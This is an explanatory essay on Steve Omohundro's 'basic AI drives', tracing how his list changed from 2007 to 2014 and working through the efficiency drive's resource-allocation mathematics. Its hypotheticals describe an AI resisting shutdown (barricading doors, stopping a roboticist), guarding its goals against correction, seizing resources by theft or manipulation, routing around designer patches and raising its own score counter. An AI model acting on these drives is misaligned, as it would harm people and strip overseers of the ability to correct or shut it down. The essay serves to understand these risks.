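# Omohundro's efficiency and creativity drives: from six basic AI drives to four categories

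## Rational agents, resources and what Omohundro calls a drive

The basic AI drives are instrumental goals that, according to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, almost any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system will come to pursue, whatever its designers intended. An agent pursues an instrumental goal, or subgoal, only because it helps achieve a primary goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake. Omohundro set out the idea in talks and papers from 2007 onwards, while he ran Self-Aware Systems, a company that was trying to build self-improving software.

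Omohundro has grouped the drives in more than one way, and one of his schemes has four categories. Self-protective drives lead an agent to prevent the loss of its resources, in which he includes the agent itself and its goals. Acquisition drives lead it to gain new resources. Efficiency drives lead it to get more out of the resources it already has, and creativity drives lead it to look for new ways of turning resources into whatever it values. The first two have had most of the attention because the frightening scenarios come from them, but all four rest on the same argument about rational agents and scarce resources.

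### The chess robot

Omohundro's best-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), begins with the warning that even a chess-playing robot will be dangerous unless its designers take great care. He kept returning to this example for years afterwards. The robot's one goal is to win as many games as it can against good players, which includes nothing about self-defence, money or other people's computers.

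A robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to keep its power on, because it can't win games while unplugged. This weakens the reassurance roboticists like to give nervous visitors, that they can always unplug the machine. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that if the robot concludes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, permanently stopping the roboticist becomes a subgoal, because a goal that is only about chess puts no negative weight on murder. The robot will also resist anyone who tries to add checkers to its goals, because playing checkers would take time away from chess.

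The robot also has reason to rewrite its own algorithms, because better code improves its chess. In an article that Omohundro posted on the Self-Aware Systems website, the robot studies computer science and compiler design to do this. Money buys chess books, tutors and computing time, and a robot that cares only about chess has no objection to robbing a bank to get it.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces each of these steps to a single conditional: if your goal is good chess, and something else would get you more or better chess, you should pursue it. He chose chess because the goal is easy to understand and seems harmless. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows the logic easily, while people in his lecture audiences have stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence.

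### The rule behind the robot's choices

The economics here is the theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 for gambles with known odds. Later theorists extended it to gambles with unknown odds. A rational agent in this theory has two separate parts, its preferences and its beliefs.

The preferences take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number saying how much the agent wants it. For a chess program, Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, suggests the total number of games it wins in a given future. The beliefs are probabilities for what will follow from each action. The expected utility of an action is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A rational agent takes the action for which this average is highest:

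$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, *o* an outcome, *P(o | a)* the probability the agent gives to that outcome if it takes that action, and *U(o)* the outcome's utility. "Arg max" picks out the action that makes the sum largest, and *a\** is the agent's choice. After acting, the agent sees what happened and revises its probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, but its utility function doesn't change.

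An example with invented numbers shows how self-protection can follow from maximizing expected utility. Suppose the chess robot hears a technician coming. If it keeps playing, it estimates a 90% chance that the technician will unplug it before it wins another game and a 10% chance of an undisturbed run of 1,000 wins, for an expected utility of 100. If it stops to barricade the door, it loses time worth 50 wins but raises the chance of an undisturbed run to 80%, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 950, or 760. The robot therefore barricades the door, even though the calculation assigns no value to survival itself. A machine need not have feelings to "want" to stay on in Omohundro's sense, because the word only describes which action has the higher expected utility.

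An agent's behavior depends on exactly what its utility function measures. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, points out that a chess robot will have an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function rewards a large number in the register, the robot can raise the number directly without playing chess. Changing the register doesn't increase its utility if the function instead rewards winning actual games.

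Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, uses the control system for Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence, to show why designers would build a machine this way. The goal "Stop incoming missiles from causing harm" is inadequate because it ignores costs. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece, or $100,000 in total, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. Suppose, for simplicity, that harm is measured in dollars and interceptions always work. A rocket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 million of damage carries an expected harm of $10,000, so the system should let it fall. If the chance is one in ten, the system should fire, because the expected harm is $1 million. Even designers who know no economics will, if they care about the result, write down something close to a utility function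 and maximise its expectation.

No real machine can follow the rule exactly. In Omohundro's fuller version, the agent receives a sensation and chooses an action at each of *N* time steps, and its utility function ranks whole sequences of sensations. A straightforward calculation of the best action takes on the order of *N* × *S^N* × *A^N* computational steps, where *S* is the number of possible sensations and *A* the number of possible actions. With ten sensations, ten actions and ten time steps, the calculation takes about 10²¹ steps.

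Omohundro also describes "rationally shaped" systems, which come as close to full rationality as their computing power allows. With very little computing power, the best design is a fixed response to each stimulus. As computing power increases, learning becomes worthwhile, then memory of past episodes, then deliberation, and eventually self-improvement. He argues that any sufficiently powerful system will still have the drives, even if it only approximates full rationality. A weak system may be unable to act on them fully at first, but it will have reason to gather resources and improve itself until it can.

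### Four resources, and more of them never hurts

Everything the chess robot does uses up or occupies something physical. Omohundro names four fundamental resources: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do useful work. Computation needs all four, as does construction. An agent can use a given unit of any of them for only one thing at a time, and it cannot recover time or free energy once used. Money matters to the robot only because people will exchange it for these resources or for things made from them.

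Omohundro describes a rational self-improving system as a device for converting resources into expected utility, adapting an old joke that programmers are devices for converting pizza into code. The resources are matter, free energy, space and time. Agents with different utility functions use these same resources for different ends: a wealth-seeking agent turns them into money, and an altruistic one turns them into attempts at world peace.

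How does the output change as the input grows? It can level off, Omohundro argues, but it cannot fall, because the agent can leave any excess unused. Take the best plan available to an agent with a fixed stock of resources and then double the stock. The old plan is still available: the agent carries it out as before and ignores the rest. Its best option with the larger stock is therefore at least as good as its best option with the smaller one. (The step assumes that an idle resource costs nothing to keep.)

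Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, makes the same point about software. Giving a program more room for its code either lowers its best achievable running time or leaves it unchanged, since the shorter version remains an option. The time often drops because the program can use the extra room to store answers it would otherwise have to recompute. The gains usually shrink as the program grows.

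The argument for drives requires that extra resources help an agent, not just that they never hurt, because an agent that gains nothing from a second power station has no reason to acquire one. Omohundro generalises that most goals take physical or computational resources to achieve, and that an agent with more resources can usually achieve them more fully or with greater certainty. The robot can search more chess positions, play more games, or keep a spare copy of itself in case of fire.

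### From shared resources to drives

Four agents that play chess, prove theorems, make money and work for peace, respectively, may have utility functions with nothing in common. Yet each turns the same four resources into utility, so each would do better with more of them and worse if it wasted what it has. All four therefore arrive at the same instrumental goals. Because these goals appear in a wide range of systems, Omohundro calls them drives, which he defines as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts them.

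Omohundro intends the word "drive" to invite comparison with hunger or fear. He describes a drive as a natural pressure that a careful choice of utility function can counteract, rather than an instinct that somebody installed or a law that the agent cannot break. An agent gives something up when it resists the pressure. A chess robot that refuses to rob banks, for example, will have less money for tutors and computing time, so other things being equal it will win fewer games. It will refuse only if its utility function assigns more value to refusing than to the lost wins.

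Designers can counteract a drive, but the incentive behind it remains. The Self-Aware Systems article gives the example of a chess robot that has found it can get money by robbing people at cash machines. If its designers give it a "revulsion" to standing within ten feet of a cash machine, it stands ten feet away and robs people there. If they teach it that stealing money is wrong, it steals something else. If they forbid taking things by force, it hires somebody to do the taking. Each patch discourages one behaviour, but money remains just as useful for chess.

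An agent may also act against a drive when following it would serve the agent's goals less well. For instance, agents normally protect their utility functions, because an agent whose goals are changed will stop working toward its current ones. But Omohundro expects that a very poor system might accept payment to add a marketer's products to its goals, and that a defeated military system would give up some of its goals rather than be destroyed.

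The reasoning doesn't apply to a few goals, which Omohundro calls "perverse". His example is the goal of turning yourself off, since an agent with that goal has no reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. An agent that wants to use up its resources has no reason to acquire more, because it would only have more to get rid of. He also mentions agents that want to be wrong about the world. In a March 2008 talk, he described a utility function that counts the time during which the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero. An agent with that function does best by erasing it. Omohundro sets all of these goals aside, arguing that people build machines for practical purposes and have no practical use for machines with such goals.

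Omohundro applies the drives to anything that is trying to accomplish something, not just machines. His examples include animal minds, companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria.

### Why self-improvement should make a system more rational

This account describes agents that follow the formula, at least approximately. Many AI systems have no explicit utility function, but Omohundro argues that a system able to examine and change itself will move towards rational behaviour whatever its original design, because irrational choices waste resources.

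Omohundro calls a flaw in an agent's preferences a vulnerability if it uses up the agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. His simplest example is a circular preference. Someone might prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person could drive from Palo Alto to San Francisco, on to Berkeley, and back to Palo Alto, and consider every leg an improvement, yet end up where they started with less time and fuel. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the number it assigned to Palo Alto would have to be higher than itself.

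Beliefs can contain vulnerabilities as well. Suppose an agent gives each horse in a two-horse race a 60% chance of winning. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first horse wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1.00 whichever horse wins. Omohundro draws on a theorem from economics that an agent free of all such vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximises expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities.

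Evolution removes animals' vulnerabilities slowly and only in part. Omohundro recalls a male bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would remove this behaviour if shiny bumpers were common, but it acts only on situations that occur. A self-improving system can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and it has an incentive to repair them when the benefit outweighs the resources required. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes rational systems as a kind of attracting surface for systems that improve themselves. *AI prediction case study 5* notes that this argument assumes AIs will seek to restate their goals as a utility function.

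## How the list of drives changed between 2007 and 2014

The best-known list of drives has six entries and comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He was already using four categories in September 2007: self-protective, acquisition, efficiency and creativity drives. In early 2008 he was circulating both lists. The four categories also appear in a 2012 book chapter, so the dates of the two publications can give the false impression that he started with six drives and later condensed them into four.

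### Four drives, then two, then three

On 9 September 2007 Omohundro spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco on AI and the future of humanity. He said that almost any goal gives rise to four classes of subgoal: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. He described creativity as the search for new subgoals that would raise an agent's utility.

The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), has the same four drives in the same order. Omohundro revised it on 21 January 2008 and kept the creativity drive. Four days later he revised *The Basic AI Drives*, which has no creativity drive, but it is very unlikely that he changed his mind about creativity in between.

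The number of drives also varies across Omohundro's talks from the same months. At Stanford, on 24 October 2007, he described two drives, self-preservation and resource acquisition. He spent much of that talk on efficiency, but presented it as a method for designing good software and hardware. He raised the two drives near the end, when he warned computer architects that a machine whose only goal is to maximise its own performance will resist being turned off and try to take other people's resources.

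On 4 November, at a weekend meeting on nanotechnology and AI, Omohundro announced four drives. The edited transcript covers only three of them (efficiency, preventing the loss of resources, and acquisition) before turning to law and human altruism. Slides 14 and 15 are also missing from the transcript and may have covered the fourth drive, so the transcript is poor evidence that he had dropped creativity.

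In a ten-minute talk in March 2008, Omohundro followed the new paper instead, mentioning efficiency only as an example of self-improvement and finishing with acquisition. He seems to have fitted the list to the time and the audience, and nothing in these talks suggests that he thought there was one right number of drives.

### The six headings of 2008

The count of six drives comes from the headings in *The Basic AI Drives*, according to which AIs will want to improve themselves, be rational, preserve their utility functions, prevent counterfeit utility, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro doesn't number the drives himself, and his abstract mentions "a number of" them.

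The headings follow the steps of an argument. Omohundro starts with a system that can alter itself and works out what it would have to look after, beginning with its goals and ending with its resources. In 2007 he had sorted the drives by what an agent can do with resources, which produced a different list.

Self-improvement comes first in the 2008 list because a change to an agent's own software or hardware affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm, more compact data storage or a better learning technique helps the system for as long as it runs. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent such changes. If they lock the system out of its own code, it will treat the lock as another problem to solve. If they give it a "revulsion" to changing its code, it can build a separate, improved machine to do the work, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and rewrite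 the new layer.

Omohundro derives rationality from the risk that self-modification also poses to the agent's goals. If the chess robot's goal is only implicit in the structure of a complicated program, a later rewrite could easily destroy it. The robot therefore has reason to write its goals down explicitly. If it has more than one goal, such as chess and checkers, it also has reason to give them numerical weights so that it can trade one against the other, which results in a utility function.

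Omohundro thinks that an agent that maximises expected utility will usually continue to do so, because it will predict that any departure from this rule would lower its expected utility. He allows two exceptions. An agent with a mistaken model of the world might benefit by accident from a change that looked bad to it. And an agent that cares about somebody else's welfare might give away some of its computing resources, which would leave it less able to calculate the best action.

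Omohundro extends the point to groups whose members have conflicting goals. A couple who spend their free time arguing about how to spend it would both be better off compromising, so both have a reason to settle on joint preferences. A member can also gain by taking over the group and imposing its own goals on the rest.

Under the heading on preserving the utility function, Omohundro argues that a change of goals can be worse for an agent than destruction. He imagines an arsonist altering a book-loving agent's utility function so that the agent loves burning books. Destroying the agent would only have stopped it from collecting books, whereas the altered agent burns them. To guard against this, an agent can keep copies of its utility function in several places and use encryption and error detection to catch tampering.

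An agent may still have reason to alter its own utility function in a few situations. If storage is very scarce, it might delete the parts of the function that it will probably never need. If it faces an enemy, it might add a preference for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal that preference to deter the enemy. Omohundro credits this example to Carl Shulman.

An agent may also build helpers whose goals differ from its own. A chess robot that needs a lot of sorting done could build a machine that cares only about better sorting algorithms. Designers might try to prevent a robot population explosion by making each robot want only one offspring, but a robot could still build one that wants many offspring of its own.

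Counterfeit utility is a high score without the achievement that the score should measure. One example is the chess robot that raises its win counter without playing. Omohundro also describes a real case in Eurisko, a 1976 AI program that learned from its own actions. Eurisko rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only found highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It earned a very high rating because it appeared partly responsible for everything that happened.

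Omohundro compares this with forged banknotes, cheating in exams and authors who review their own books. He expects a robot that values real games to guard against counterfeit utility by predicting how a change would affect its behavior before making it. The robot would reject a change that kept it busy raising a counter, because it would then win fewer games.

On self-protection, the 2008 paper adds that a robot built to want to run for only a fixed period will, unless it is designed with great care, have reason to create helpers that have no such limit. The paper also states that a strong agent may have an incentive to attack before others can threaten it, while a weak one may try to set up institutions that protect the weak.

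The last heading combines resource acquisition and efficiency, but Omohundro expects them to have very different effects. An agent can acquire resources by exploring and trading or by theft, fraud, coercion and murder, and unless its goals include other people's interests, it has no reason to consider the harm it does. He expects the drive for efficiency to have mainly good consequences, with systems compressing their data, learning more from each experience and doing only the physical work they need to. The discussion of these benefits takes up one short paragraph of a ten-page paper, which partly explains why readers remember the paper for its warnings.

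### Four categories again in 2012

Omohundro's lists kept changing after 2008. His abstract for a talk at Monash University in Australia, which Self-Aware Systems posted in July 2011, gives a longer list. Besides improving and protecting themselves, systems will have drives to avoid being shut down, make copies of themselves, take over resources, build hardware without any control, and manipulate people and economies. The list ends with "etc." Avoiding shutdown is already a form of self-protection, and building hardware is more a particular behavior than a general aim, so a list like this could go on for a long time.

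Omohundro's 2012 chapter, *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, goes back to sorting the drives by resources. The four categories are drives that prevent the loss of resources, gain new ones, use them better, or find new ways to get utility from them. He calls the grouping convenient and says he will concentrate on the first three categories because they cause the biggest issues. The chapter has a section on each of those three but none on the fourth, creativity.

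The grouping is easiest to see in symbols, although Omohundro doesn't write it this way himself. Let *R* stand for the agent's resources and *f* for its current way of turning them into utility:

$$\text{expected utility}=f(R)$$

Self-protective drives stop *R* from shrinking, and acquisition drives make it grow. Efficiency and creativity drives improve *f*, so that the same *R* yields more. Efficiency drives lead a system to do its existing tasks with fewer resources, while creativity drives lead it to find other things worth doing.

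Suppose the chess robot has 100 hours of computer time and needs one hour for each win. If a crash would waste 20 of those hours, making a backup is self-protective. Renting another 20 hours is acquisition. A faster search routine that wins a game in 50 minutes is an efficiency improvement, and gives the robot 120 wins in its original 100 hours. The robot might instead spend 10 hours on something it has never tried, such as studying its opponents' old games, and then win every 45 minutes, again finishing with 120 wins. This is creativity by Omohundro's definition, because the robot has found a new subgoal, but the results alone don't distinguish it from the faster search routine.

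Most of the 2012 chapter's discussion of drives concerns self-protection. A "hardening" drive leads an agent to strengthen its physical structure, and a "redundancy" drive leads it to duplicate its important information and computations. A "dispersion" drive leads it to spread itself out, since most damage is local. Because other agents may lie to it, manipulate it or break into its systems to use its resources, the agent also has reason to detect deception and invest in security.

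Omohundro proposes "energy encryption", in which a weak agent scrambles its stored free energy so that only its secret key can unscramble it. If a stronger agent attacks, the owner deletes the key and the energy becomes useless to the attacker, who would have done better to trade. Omohundro also thinks that neither of two agents can take over the other if their relative strength falls within a certain range. Fighting wastes both agents' resources, so he expects each to seek peace within that range.

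Acquisition drives favour speed because an agent that obtains a resource early can use it for longer and, Omohundro adds, can keep rivals from getting it first. Most resources are in space, so even a chess machine has a reason to build a spaceship. If someone else owns what the agent needs, the agent may trade, manipulate, steal or dominate, depending on how strong it thinks the owner is. Information is also worth acquiring, through trade, spying or better sensors.

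The chapter's abstract lists six drives: self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement. It doesn't mention the four categories. Compared with the six drives of 2008, this list omits rationality and counterfeit utility, adds replication, and splits acquisition and efficiency into separate entries.

In the chapter, Omohundro refers readers to his two earlier papers for details but doesn't explain what happened to the 2008 headings. The table below follows his placement where the chapter discusses a drive under one of its categories, and the other rows are a reconstruction.

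| Drive in 2008 | Where it went in 2012 | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Efficiency | Omohundro's own: he derives self-improvement from the need to restructure a system for greater efficiency |
| Rationality | No category | Reconstruction: he argues for rationality before he introduces the drives |
| Preserving the utility function | Self-protective | Omohundro's own: he calls the utility function a system's most precious component |
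| Preventing counterfeit utility | Self-protective | Omohundro's own: he discusses addiction and false reward signals there |
| Self-protection | Self-protective | Omohundro's own |
| Acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Split between acquisition and efficiency | Reconstruction: the subjects match, but he doesn't mention the split |

Three of the six headings in the 2008 list ended up in the self-protective category, and none became the creativity category, which matches the fourth drive in the 2007 talk. The 2012 chapter therefore looks more like a return to the 2007 scheme than a condensed version of the 2008 list.

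The chapter isn't entirely consistent about creativity. Near the end, Omohundro discusses psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which runs from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. He writes that its higher levels add "prosocial, compassionate and creative drives" to the basic rational ones, and that he would like to build the best of these into machines. But if creativity arises from almost any goal, nobody should have to build it in. He may have meant two things by creativity, a human urge to make things and a machine's search for new ways to achieve its goal, but he doesn't distinguish them.

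### Where the categories overlap

Replication is hard to place in the scheme. Omohundro discusses it under self-protection, because an agent with many copies can lose a few without disaster. But a chess robot that values its copies' games would want copies even if accidents never happened, since two robots can play more chess than one. The copies also need hardware, which the robot has to acquire. Omohundro sometimes treats replication as a separate drive. He lists it separately in the abstract of the 2012 chapter, and names it alongside the self-protective and acquisition drives in a passage on Maslow.

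Replication also depends on the wording of the goal more than the other drives do. A chess robot that values only the games played by its original program on its original hardware gains no utility directly from a copy's wins. If it values copies' games as much as its own, it has reason to make as many copies as it can. Omohundro says a robot that values good chess by any player will normally preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's. But if another machine were just as committed and used resources better, the robot would sacrifice itself.

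Exploration is hard to classify partly because the word has two meanings. In the 2012 chapter, the exploration drive is a search for distant resources, so it belongs under acquisition. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro includes exploration under creativity, saying that systems will want to explore new ways of increasing their utility. Surveying an asteroid for metal fits the first meaning, and trying an unusual chess opening fits the second. A telescope might serve both purposes, and its owner may not know in advance whether using it will lead to more metal or to a new use for metal the owner already has.

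Self-improvement can serve any of the four categories. The chess robot might rewrite its code to keep intruders out, to find cheap computer time, to search positions faster or to invent a new style of play. In 2007 Omohundro didn't list self-improvement as a drive, because he was asking what else self-improving systems would want. In 2012 he put it under efficiency, which fits the faster search better than the protection against intruders.

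Fusion power is the hardest case to classify. Omohundro placed the invention of fusion reactors under acquisition in 2007 and again in 2012. He kept it there in a 2013 version of the argument, but described solar and fusion energy as new methods for using existing resources, which sounds much more like efficiency or creativity. Suppose the chess robot owns a tank of hydrogen and works out how to fuse it. It has gained a great deal if it counts its resources in usable energy, but if it counts the hydrogen, it has only found a better use for the same stock. The definitions don't specify which way to count.

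The drives can also conflict. A spare copy of the robot's data takes up storage that the robot could use for chess positions, so an agent that followed only the efficiency drive might delete its backups. Omohundro notes that an agent must balance hardening and redundancy against efficiency.

So the four categories overlap when used to sort actions, and they work better for sorting reasons for acting. Making a copy can both protect the robot and produce more chess, and an observer who knows both reasons can predict more than one who knows only the first. For example, if the robot's data were already perfectly safe, the protective reason would disappear but the other would remain. The categories are still useful on this reading, but they can't be used to count drives or to decide whether replication or self-improvement deserves its own heading.

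### Self-improvement replaces creativity

In February 2013 Omohundro posted a preprint of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, along with a shorter post that draws on it. The post again has four headings, but the fourth is now self-improvement. Under it Omohundro describes systems that redesign themselves completely to make better use of their resources. To do so, they need a precise model of their own design and an explicit utility function. He treats any irrationality as an opportunity for improvement, so this heading also covers the rationality drive of 2008. None of the four headings covers the search for new subgoals, which had defined creativity in 2007.

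The abstract of the journal version, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), gives a different set of four: self-protection, resource acquisition, replication and efficiency. It omits self-improvement and lists replication separately, whereas the 2013 post discusses replication under self-protection. Omohundro's abstract for a keynote talk with almost the same title, posted by Self-Aware Systems, names self-protection, resource acquisition and self-improvement.

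Omohundro doesn't explain why he dropped creativity. The most likely reason is the one he gave in 2012, that the other drives cause the biggest issues. The 2014 article is about preventing harm from autonomous systems, and in 2007 he had presented creativity as the drive that pushes machines in a more human direction. That could justify leaving it out of a paper about danger, but it wouldn't be evidence that the drive doesn't exist. However, he never discussed creativity in these later works in as much detail as the other categories, so the case for it depends mainly on what he wrote in 2007.

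### Bostrom's list

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on Omohundro's work to publish a list of five values: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental values, meaning that achieving them would help an agent reach its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations.

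Four of Bostrom's five entries have fairly clear counterparts in Omohundro's work. Self-preservation and goal-content integrity (preserving an agent's present goals) both belong to the self-protective drives, and resource acquisition is unchanged. Cognitive enhancement means improving the agent's intelligence and rationality, so it covers much of the first two headings in Omohundro's 2008 paper.

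Bostrom's "technological perfection" is closest to Omohundro's efficiency drive. At its simplest, it means seeking more efficient ways to turn a given set of inputs into outputs the agent values. A program might seek faster algorithms, and an agent that builds things might seek engineering methods that use less material and energy. Omohundro puts both of these goals under efficiency.

Bostrom's list has no separate entry for creativity. Part of Omohundro's creativity drive would fall under technological perfection, since he credits the drive in his 2007 paper with new devices, processes and algorithms. A new subgoal that involves no new technology, such as the chess robot's decision to study its opponents' old games, is harder to place.

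Bostrom does discuss inventiveness, but as a limit on predicting an agent's methods. According to a passage in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a superintelligence could find clever and counterintuitive ways to pursue these values, perhaps using undiscovered physics. An observer could therefore predict that it would seek resources, but not how. Omohundro's creativity drive, by contrast, is a prediction that almost any capable agent will look for new methods.

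## Efficient computation: dividing resources and improving algorithms

Omohundro's main argument for the efficiency drive is that an agent spends resources on an improvement once and benefits from it for as long as the agent runs. The agent must discover or buy the improvement, then spend time and energy installing it, but every later use of the improved part uses fewer resources.

Suppose the chess robot spends 1,000 units of computing time on finding and installing a faster search routine, which then saves 2 units every time it runs. After *n* runs,

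$$\text{net gain}=2n-1000$$

After 500 runs, the new routine has saved as much as it took to create, and after 10,000 runs the robot has a net saving of 19,000 units. A chess program may use some of its routines millions of times in a game, so even a tiny saving per use can add up to the resources needed to improve the routine within a single game.

Omohundro also points out that the robot gains more by making the change early. If it has 10,000 runs ahead of it and waits until 4,000 have passed, its net gain drops from 19,000 units to 11,000.

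Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how long the robot expects to keep running. If someone will unplug it after 400 runs, the new routine leaves it 200 units worse off. Failed searches also count. If only one attempt in ten finds a faster routine, the robot uses about 10,000 units for each success and needs 5,000 runs to recover them. It may also find a still better routine before the first has saved as much as its search used, and the time it saves has no value unless the robot has another use for it. The drive should therefore be strong in a long-lived machine that repeats the same operations, and weak in one built for a single short job.

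### Two programs in a fixed space

An agent can also get more from its resources by dividing them better among its subsystems. Omohundro's rule for this, the resource balance principle, is that at the best allocation, a little more of a resource adds the same expected utility in every subsystem.

Omohundro derives the principle from two programs that share a fixed amount of storage, *S*. Program 1 gets *s*₁ units and program 2 gets the remaining *s*₂. Each program's average running time, *T*₁ or *T*₂, falls as the program gets more room. The agent wants the total time to be as short as possible, so its utility is the negative of that total:

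$$U=-T_1(s_1)-T_2(S-s_1)$$

At the best split, moving a tiny amount of space from one program to the other makes no difference to the total. The derivative of *U* with respect to *s*₁ is therefore zero, which gives

$$-T_1'(s_1)=-T_2'(s_2)$$

Each side of this equation is the time a program would save per unit of extra space. If program 1 would save more than program 2, the agent should move space from program 2 to program 1 until the two savings are equal.

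For example, suppose the running times are 400/*s*₁ and 100/*s*₂, with 90 units of space to share. The savings are 400/*s*₁² and 100/*s*₂², which are equal when *s*₁ is twice *s*₂, so program 1 should get 60 units and program 2 should get 30. The table compares this split with two others.

| Space for programs 1 and 2 | Running times | Total time | Time saved per unit of extra space |
|---|---|---|---|
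| 45 and 45 | 8.9 and 2.2 | 11.1 | 0.198 and 0.049 |
| 60 and 30 | 6.7 and 3.3 | 10.0 | 0.111 and 0.111 |
| 72 and 18 | 5.6 and 5.6 | 11.1 | 0.077 and 0.309 |

The agent should divide the space so that both programs would gain equally from a little more of it. Program 1 takes four times as long as program 2 in the same space. Giving it four times as much space, as in the last row, makes the running times equal but is no better than dividing the space equally.

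The best split also depends on how often each program runs. If the agent runs program 2 four times for every run of program 1, a saving in program 2 counts four times, and the best split becomes 45 units for each program.

Omohundro compares dividing resources to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressure on both sides is the same. He applies this reasoning to almost anything a computer system has to share out, including working memory, learning time, the precision of each calculation, network bandwidth and heat removal. His biological example is the human chest. If a slightly larger heart would help the body more than slightly larger lungs, the heart should take some of the lungs' space. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to rebalance its resources this way early on.

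Omohundro doesn't present the mathematics as new. Economists already use the same reasoning to explain why different lines of business should end up equally profitable. His contribution is to apply it within a single mind, including to the choice of what to remember.

### Which memories, words and theorems to keep

Omohundro holds that the only purpose of a memory is to improve later decisions. On this view, a memory of an event that could never matter again is worthless, however vivid. If an agent has met a tiger and learned something that could save its life next time, it should give that memory all the space it needs.

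The value of a memory depends on how likely the agent is to need it and how much it would then help. Suppose the chance of meeting another tiger is one in 1,000, and the memory would then be worth a million units of utility. Its expected value is 1,000 units. Remembering which path has a puddle might have a 50% chance of being useful, but if it would be worth only 10 units, its expected value is 5.

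An agent can compress less important memories instead of deleting them, or merge several into a general model and discard the details. The principle concerns the value of the last bit of storage, so even memories of tigers should get only limited space. If the agent already has detailed memories of nine encounters with tigers, a tenth encounter may add almost nothing to what it knows, and the agent should keep only what was new.

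Much the same reasoning applies to words. Short words are limited, so it makes sense to use them for the concepts people mention most. Replacing an eight-syllable phrase with a two-syllable word saves 6,000 syllables over 1,000 uses, but only 12 over two uses, which probably isn't enough to justify learning the word. Omohundro cites research describing how phrases for common ideas shrink into words, while words for rarer ideas drop out of use. A rarely used warning may still need to be short, because a second's delay could be fatal.

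A theorem takes effort to prove and space to store. If hundreds of later proofs depend on it, storing it saves the agent from proving it again each time. A theorem the agent will use only once may still be worth storing if the agent will need it quickly and a lot depends on the result.

### When balancing gives the wrong answer

The two-program example works because each extra unit of space helps less than the one before. Omohundro says this is generally true of programs. Where it is false, the allocation that equalizes marginal gains can be the worst one instead of the best.

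Suppose a program with *s* units of space saves *s*² units of time, so that each unit of space helps more than the last. If two such programs get 45 units of space each, their marginal gains are equal and together they save 4,050 units of time. If one program gets all 90, it saves 8,100. A table of stored answers can behave like this if it is useless until it is complete, because one finished table saves more time than two half-finished ones.

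Sometimes the best allocation gives a subsystem nothing. If every unit of space saves three seconds in program 1 and one second in program 2, program 1 should get all the space, and the marginal gains never become equal. Mathematicians call this a corner solution. With a small correction to cover this case, the rule is that all subsystems receiving some of the resource should have equal marginal gains, and no subsystem receiving none should gain more than that from its first unit.

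Many resources also come only in whole units. Omohundro applies the principle to deciding how many memory cards to plug into a computer, but an agent can only compare whole numbers of cards and accept some imbalance.

The most common difficulty is probably that an agent doesn't know the marginal gains. It has to estimate which inputs its programs will receive and how fast each program will run on its hardware. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to learn these things by watching themselves work, but that also takes resources. In the example above, moving from an equal split to the best one saves 1.1 units of time per run, so an agent that spends 500 units on measurements recovers them after 450 runs. If the agent has already guessed a split of 55 and 35, its total time is 10.13, and it would need about 3,850 runs to recover the same 500 units.

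A well-designed agent's marginal gains will therefore usually be slightly unequal. This is consistent with the principle, because the agent also accounts for the resources needed to measure them. So an observer can't tell whether a system is efficient just by checking whether its marginal gains are equal.

### Trading program size for speed

Reilly and Lloyd (2025) note in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that the theory of computational complexity starts from a trade-off between computing time and memory. They measure time by the number of elementary logical operations a computation requires.

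Omohundro considers how a program's average running time changes with its permitted size. The most straightforward version is usually somewhere in the middle of the size range. Compressing parts of its code makes it smaller but slower, because it has to decompress them each time it runs.

Loop unrolling also uses extra space to save time. A program that adds up 100 numbers in a loop makes 100 checks, one after each addition, to see whether it has finished. If the programmer writes out four additions for each pass through the loop, the program makes only 25 checks, but its code is longer. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can also make several versions of a routine, each optimised for a different kind of input.

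A program can also store answers that it is likely to need again, which is called memoization. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, each number is the sum of the previous two. A simple recursive program for the thirtieth number computes the same earlier numbers repeatedly, so it calls itself about 2.7 million times. If it stores each number once computed, it needs only 29 additions.

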